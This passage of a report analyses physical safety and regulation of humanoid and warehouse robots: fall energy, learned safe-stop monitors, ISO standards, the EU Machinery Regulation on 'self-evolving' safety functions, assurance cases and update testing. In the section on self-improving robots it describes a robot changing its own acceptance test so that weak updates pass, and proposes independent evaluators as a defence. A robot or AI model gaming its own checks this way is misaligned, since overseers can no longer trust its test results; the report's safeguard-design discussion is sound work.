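The simplest emergency stop cuts the power to the motors, which works well for an arm bolted to the floor. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a walking humanoid would fall if it lost power, and that the fall could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

The G1's size gives a rough idea of the danger. Treat it as a stiff, uniform pole of length L = 1.24 metres and mass 32 kilograms that tips over from its feet. Its top hits the floor 1.24 metres away at a speed of

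v = √(3·g·L) ≈ 6 m/s

The fall releases about 195 joules and takes about one second from a lean of 5 degrees. A real G1 would partly fold up when its motors lost power, so it would probably land closer to its feet, but nobody could choose which way it fell.

The same robot scaled up by 40% in every dimension, to the height of an adult, would weigh 2.7 times as much and release 3.8 times as much energy in a fall, or about 750 joules.

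A robot that crouches before it switches off falls a shorter distance. Lowering the G1's centre of mass from 62 to 35 centimetres would cut the energy of its fall from 195 to about 110 joules. But the robot has to stay balanced while it crouches, which may be impossible in the middle of a spinning kick.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, study when such a controlled stop can work. Their emergency stop starts a fallback policy that brings the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. For each state x, they define

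V(x) = the probability that the fallback reaches this stance in time, with no fall or forbidden collision on the way

Sun and colleagues estimate V in simulation. The program starts from states recorded on a real robot, runs the fallback and checks whether it succeeds. They train a neural network to predict the result, with extra training on borderline states because the robot can stop easily from most ordinary ones. During use, the network triggers the fallback when V drops below a chosen threshold, ideally before a safe stop becomes impossible. They also ran the network on a real G1.

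A similar system in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) stopped a simulated G1 successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states. This is impressive because the states came from motions outside its training, but the system still failed from about 6,500 of them. Standing also requires power, so a motor fault after a successful stop could still make the robot fall.

The main argument against cutting a robot's power, that it will fall, no longer applies once it is on the floor. The robot in Beijing was on the floor, and so was the G1 in February for at least part of its thrashing. A sensible rule for public shows would be that a fallen robot lets its motors go slack and gets up only after the operator confirms that nobody is within reach. This rule might not have prevented the injury to the operator's nose in February, because he reached for the robot while it was still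 falling.

Keeping people at a distance works even if the controller fails completely. If a person walks towards the robot at speed v, and the robot needs a time t to become harmless after someone triggers the stop, the stop has to begin while the person is still at a distance of at least

D = R + v·t

where R is the robot's reach. For a person walking at 1.5 metres per second and a reach of 1.24 metres, D is about 2.7 metres if the robot loses power and takes one second to fall. If it needs two seconds to crouch, D is about 4.2 metres. Outstretched arms and the robot's own movement add to both figures. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, advises people to stay at least 3 metres from full-size walking robots, according to *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*.

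A fence at a safe distance would have prevented the June injury without any sensors or software. It would not have helped in February or September, when the robot struck or kicked at the person operating it. Operators need a stop button they can press from outside the robot's reach, and a rule against catching a falling robot. A fence also can't protect someone the robot has to touch, such as a person it is helping out of bed.

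### Standards for robots that can fall over

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was not written for humanoids. The 2025 edition has one part for robots and another for their applications and the cells they work in. According to a notice from the British trade association MTA, the standard doesn't address the risks of robots that move around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

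ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, on legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, still under review. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told an industry conference that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028, ZDNet Korea reports. In January 2026, a European committee began work on adopting it, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

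According to its public summary, the draft sets requirements for all significant hazards, both in normal use and in misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. The summary doesn't include any limits or tests. Franklin says the standard has to address falls caused by a loss of power, so makers may have to show what their robot does when the power fails.

ISO 25785-1 would not have applied to these shows even if it had been finished, because it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also does not cover robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. The revised ISO 13482 for service robots is more relevant, since it covers personal and commercial uses and addresses physical contact with people. ISO lists it as a final draft awaiting approval.

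China already has a more specific standard, which requires a humanoid that loses its connection to go into a safe state, for example by freezing or slowly lowering its arms, and not to thrash (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). If the reports of a lost connection are right, the robot in Beijing did what this standard is meant to prevent. However, freezing is safe only for a robot that is lying down or standing stably, because one that freezes in mid-stride will fall.

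### Injuries per hour of use

We can't calculate from these videos how often humanoids injure people per hour of use. News reports describe three people hurt in the first half of 2026: the man in February, a child hit by a dancing G1's arm at a festival in March (according to Lim), and the boy in June. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* reports that China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in those six months, but production figures don't show how long the robots ran.

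If 40,000 robots ran for 50 hours each, three injuries would be a rate of 1.5 per million hours. If they ran for only 5 hours each, the rate would be 15 per million hours, and if only one injury in ten also reached the news, it would be 150. Chance adds more uncertainty, because even a complete count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 injuries in the same number of hours.

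The known cases are also skewed towards public shows, because audiences film them. A video of a robot in a clown wig kicking a child will go viral, whereas an accident in a closed workshop may never become public. According to Futurism, the public learned only through a whistleblower that a robot at the US company Figure AI had narrowly missed an employee and left a deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Some footage is also hard to verify. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, could not independently confirm a video of a sprinting humanoid that crashed into a wall.

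The videos also do not show that the G1 is more dangerous than its competitors. It may appear in many of them because many shows use it. Martial-arts routines are also unusually risky. *A Kung Fu Athlete Bot That Can Do It All Day* (2026) notes that such fast movements often fail, so accidents during these routines are weak evidence about the safety of a humanoid that carries boxes. To calculate a useful accident rate, operators would have to log running hours, falls and contacts with people for every robot, including those that never hurt anyone.

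## European machinery law and controllers that change after sale

Anyone who sells a robot in the European Union must first show that it is safe. For most robots that work on the ground, the rules come from a 2006 directive, which *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace on 20 January 2027. Lawmakers wrote the new Machinery Regulation partly to cover machines that learn. Its exclusions include aircraft, amusement-park equipment and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

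The maker assesses the risks, designs the machine to meet a list of essential health and safety requirements, documents this in a technical file, and attaches the CE marking. The maker does this alone for most machines, but an independent organisation called a notified body has to take part for some riskier categories.

Industry groups have asked for later dates. In its *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), the machine-tool association CECIMO asked for the cybersecurity rules to be delayed until 11 December 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 but did not change the January date. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) concerns a further amendment, on digitalisation and common specifications, which was still a proposal in June.

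### Which learned systems need outside assessment

A notified body will have to assess systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". A safety function protects people from a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A neural network that stops a robot when it detects a person on camera performs a safety function, but one that only chooses which crate to lift next does not. The rule covers both safety components sold separately and systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole machine.

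The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and it is unclear whether the term includes a network whose weights no longer change after sale. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A maker can argue that a frozen network is incapable of learning, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense. The recitals also justify outside assessment partly by dependence on data and by opacity, and frozen networks have both properties. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that "self-evolving behaviour" covers far more than many technologists would assume.

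The maker's argument fits the word "self-evolving" better, but the opposing argument fits the stated purpose. Policies such as the one that controls OpenAI's robot hand are even harder to classify, because their weights stay fixed while their behaviour adapts through memory.

A maker who wins this argument may still need the assessment. A separately sold device that detects people belongs to another category, in which the maker can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European technical standards, and authorities presume that makers who follow them comply with the law. If no such standard covers a learned detector, the maker needs a notified body even if the network is frozen.

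### What the control system must guarantee and record

Some duties apply to every machine with a control system:

- The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
- The loss of a wireless connection must not create a hazard.
- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration.
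- A log must show which versions of safety software people have uploaded since the sale, and keep each entry for five years.

Three more apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data about the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep them for one year.
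- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

An autonomous mobile robot must also work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Where relevant, it needs a remote supervisory function and must not operate while that function is inactive.

A "defined task" is easy to state for a robot that carries crates between two shelves, but much harder for a vision-language-action model that accepts any written instruction. The model's maker would probably have to list permitted tasks and make the robot refuse the rest.

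The two logs exist only to demonstrate conformity when an authority requests them and gives reasons. The Regulation therefore gives injured people and researchers no right to see them, although logs could settle disputes such as the one about the humanoid that hit its operator in February 2026.

### When a modification makes someone a manufacturer

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for that whole machine, including a new conformity assessment. If the machine belongs to an assembly of machines and the risk assessment shows that the change affects the safety of only that machine, the duties don't extend to the rest of the assembly. A modification, physical or digital, is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

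1. It happens after the machine has gone on sale or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

The fourth condition makes the definition narrow. If a warehouse operator retrains a robot to carry taller stacks and the robot then needs a wider base to avoid tipping over, the operator becomes its manufacturer. If retraining instead makes the robot cut corners more closely, the risk rises, but the existing scanner and brakes may still be enough. If they are, the modification is not substantial, although the operator still has duties to its workers under other laws.

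Importers and distributors face a stricter test, under which they count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. Private owners who modify a machine for their own use do not become manufacturers.

### The AI Act after July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would originally have applied its full rules for high-risk systems to machinery, alongside the machinery rules. Since the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI in machinery, including those on classification and on testing in real conditions. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, makers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

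The Commission now has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 October 2026 | Deadline for member states to notify the Commission of their penalties |
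| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
| 2 August 2028 | Date by which the new requirements for high-risk AI in machinery must apply |

AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if the law requires an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the machine itself. The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore matters again in 2028, because a maker whose frozen network needs no assessment by a notified body could also avoid the new AI requirements.

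Notified bodies will have to assess learned safety functions for more than eighteen months before these detailed requirements apply. Existing standards will only partly help. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), the Commission had nearly finished reviewing about 670 standards for use under the new Regulation and planned to restrict some of them where they don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime and to take the state of science into account. Makers may also rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until equivalent ones exist for machinery.

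### Three versions of one warehouse robot

Suppose a company sells a wheeled robot that carries crates through a warehouse where people walk. A learned policy steers the robot, and a laser scanner with conventional software stops it when somebody comes too close.

In the first version, the company trains the policy, tests it and freezes it. The scanner protects people, so the text is fairly clear that the policy doesn't need a notified body. If the company replaces the scanner with a neural network that recognises people in camera images, that network performs a safety function, and the dispute about frozen networks applies to it.

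The second version adapts during use. It estimates the load and the grip of the floor and adjusts its driving within approved limits. Whether it needs a notified body depends on what the estimate controls. Let the robot's speed be v, its reaction time t and its braking deceleration b, and let a person walk towards it at speed w. To stop before they meet, it has to react at a distance of

D = v·t + v²/(2b) + w·(t + v/b)

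For v = 1.5 m/s, t = 0.2 seconds and w = 1.6 m/s, the distance is 2.97 metres on a slippery floor with b = 1.5 m/s² and 1.50 metres on a good floor with b = 4 m/s². If the robot always reacts at 3 metres and uses its estimate only to take corners smoothly, the adaptation has no safety function. If the estimate can shorten the distance to 1.5 metres, a wrong estimate can injure somebody, so the adaptation is part of a safety function. A learned estimator that does this and keeps changing in use is the clearest case for assessment by a notified body. The company would also have to show that no permitted setting is dangerous, which means testing the shortest distance on the worst floor.

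In the third version, the company collects data from all its robots, retrains the policy every month and sends out new weights. The company has planned these updates, so they don't count as substantial modifications. Its original risk assessment has to cover them, because makers must consider software updates that they foresee at the time of sale. But the text does not specify how precisely they must foresee them. A plan that fixes the top speed, the permitted areas and the tests that each version must pass is much more useful to an assessor than a plan to "improve navigation every month", which contains almost nothing to check.

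It is also unclear whether the third robot is "self-evolving", since engineers decide on each update and the robot doesn't change itself. If the retrained network performs a safety function, the cautious reading is that the robot counts as self-evolving. The choice of conformity assessment procedure then affects how updates are handled. Under EU type-examination in its standard form, the notified body approves a design, and changes that may affect conformity need additional approval. Under full quality assurance, the notified body assesses and monitors the company's procedures, which may suit monthly updates better. After five years, the log would hold about 60 versions of the safety software.

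### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Machinery Regulation does not require one by that name, but the technical file needs much of the same material. For the first warehouse robot, part of the case might look like this:

- **Claim:** The robot stops before anyone walking towards it at up to 1.6 m/s reaches it.
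- **Argument:** It needs 2.97 metres to do so, and the scanner detects people at 3 metres.
- **Evidence:** Braking tests, measurements of the reaction time and scanner tests.
- **Operating conditions:** A dry, level floor, the approved maximum load, a top speed of 1.5 m/s, and no part of the load projecting in front of the scanner.

The argument doesn't include the policy, so the company can replace all the weights without weakening this claim, provided that separate software enforces the speed limit and always lets the scanner's stop command through. A polished floor that reduces the deceleration to 1 m/s² raises the necessary distance to about 4.1 metres, and the claim then fails even though the software hasn't changed. A new task can also make the claim fail. For example, if the robot carries ladders that project a metre forwards, it can hit someone before it has stopped.

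Other evidence depends more directly on the policy:

| Evidence | After new weights | In a new environment | For a new task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Braking tests | Still valid | Valid only for similar floors | Valid only up to the tested load |
| Tests of a separate, unchanged person detector | Still valid if camera height and robot speed stay within the tested range | Doubtful with new lighting or clothing | Doubtful if the load blocks the view |
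| Proof that a safety filter works for any command | Still valid if its model and error bounds do not depend on the policy | Valid only if its assumptions hold | Valid only if the unsafe states are the same |
| Error bound measured with the old policy | No longer valid without an argument about the change | No longer valid | No longer valid |
| Success rate in trials | Has to be measured again | Has to be measured again | Has to be measured again |

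Old trial results still help in choosing tests, because situations that were difficult for one version are likely to be difficult for the next. But they cannot establish a failure rate for a version that was not tested in those trials.

### Testing a robot that keeps improving

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, examine robots that improve themselves from physical experience. They separate the procedure that decides which changes to keep from an independent evaluator, a set of test tasks that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify. This separation matters most when the robot can also change its own acceptance test, because that test could come to approve updates that don't make the robot better.

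The tests also change. When evaluators add new tasks, old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Zhou and colleagues propose either retesting earlier versions on the enlarged set or comparing all versions on a fixed subset. For the warehouse robot, the company could keep 500 unchanged trials for comparison and add new ones whenever a customer installs different shelves. The fixed trials would show whether the policy has got worse at familiar work, and the new ones would cover conditions missing from the original evidence.

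The comparison should include the version that the notified body first approved. If each update may be 1% less successful than the one before, twelve monthly updates could each pass and together reduce the success rate by about 11%. Chance failures of the test add up too. Suppose training produces one harmful update a month and the test wrongly accepts 5% of them. The chance that at least one reaches the robots within a year is

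1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Repeating the full set of trials for every update would be expensive. To keep claiming a failure rate below one in 1,000, the company would need about 100 hours of failure-free trials every month.

Zhou and colleagues count prompts, memory, stored skills and controller code, as well as weights, among the parts that a robot can change. A company that repeated its tests only after changing the weights could miss a new prompt that sends the robot into another aisle. Zhou and colleagues find no demonstration in the literature that meets their full definition of self-directed improvement, in which a robot also gets better at improving itself. In most systems, people still choose which update to adopt.

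### Guidance on functional safety and AI

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system performing its protective functions correctly. Traditional functional-safety standards require engineers to trace each requirement to a piece of code, which is impossible with millions of learned weights. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, gives guidance but sets no binding requirements. It classifies AI systems by how they affect safety and how well existing functional-safety standards can cover their technology. It also describes designs in which a conventional component supervises the learned one, like the scanner in the first warehouse robot. ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, have been working on a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements.

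AMLAS, a method published by the University of York in 2021, explains how to build an assurance case for a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the conditions in which it will operate.
2. Derive its safety requirements.
3. Collect suitable data and justify the choice.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it against the safety requirements with independent data.
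6. Integrate it into the system and test it there.

Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. If the third warehouse robot gets new weights from new data, the company has to return to the third stage. If the robot moves to a hospital, the company has to start again at the first stage, because the robot's role and conditions have changed. AMLAS helps show which stages to repeat, but it doesn't set an acceptable failure rate or replace a notified body's approval.

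### Approving each update or approving limits

Repeated approval can delay safety fixes. Suppose 1,000 robots run 16 hours a day with a fault that injures one person every 200,000 hours. If approval of the repair takes six weeks, the robots will run for 672,000 hours in that time and injure about three people. Makers may also postpone small improvements to avoid the cost of assessment. The Machinery Regulation limits the harm from delayed fixes by requiring makers to act immediately when a machine doesn't comply. Makers could slow the robots down or withdraw them until the repair is ready, but that is expensive, so some makers might hesitate to report a fault.

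For a related reason, the *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* requests a delay of at least 24 months for the outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions, starting only once the Commission's guide to the machinery rules has settled the topic. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes the delay. Industry's complaint that "self-evolving" is unclear is reasonable, but a postponement would leave makers to assess these systems themselves while the uncertainty is greatest.

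The alternative is to approve an envelope, a set of limits within which the maker or the robot may change the controller freely. This allows fast repairs but depends on the limits being right. The X-15's adaptive controller changed its gain only within a permitted range, but it still made the tail oscillate before the aircraft broke up. For the warehouse robot, a speed limit alone would not account for the projecting ladder.

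Approving limits is reasonable where a simple, separate system enforces them and testers can examine the worst permitted combinations. A new navigation policy would then need no new approval if the scanner stayed the same. When the learned network itself protects people, no separate system enforces the limits, so someone other than the maker should examine each significant update. A faster procedure could cover updates that only lower the speed or increase the stopping margin, since their effect on this robot is easy to check.

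### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, and no federal rule requires outside approval of a warehouse robot's policy before sale. The workplace safety agency OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, including an employer's duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Makers often follow the voluntary standard R15.06, the American counterpart of ISO 10218, and injured people can sue. Without required approval, a maker can release updates quickly, but the employer has to decide whether the robot is still safe, often without access to its training data or tests.

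The rules for medical devices, which can include exoskeletons, are stricter. The Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for future software changes together with the device. The maker must describe the intended changes, the tests each must pass and their possible effects on safety, and can then release updates that follow the plan without a new application. The regulator examines the tests as well as the limits, which partly answers the objection to approving an envelope. Changes the maker did not anticipate still need a new review.
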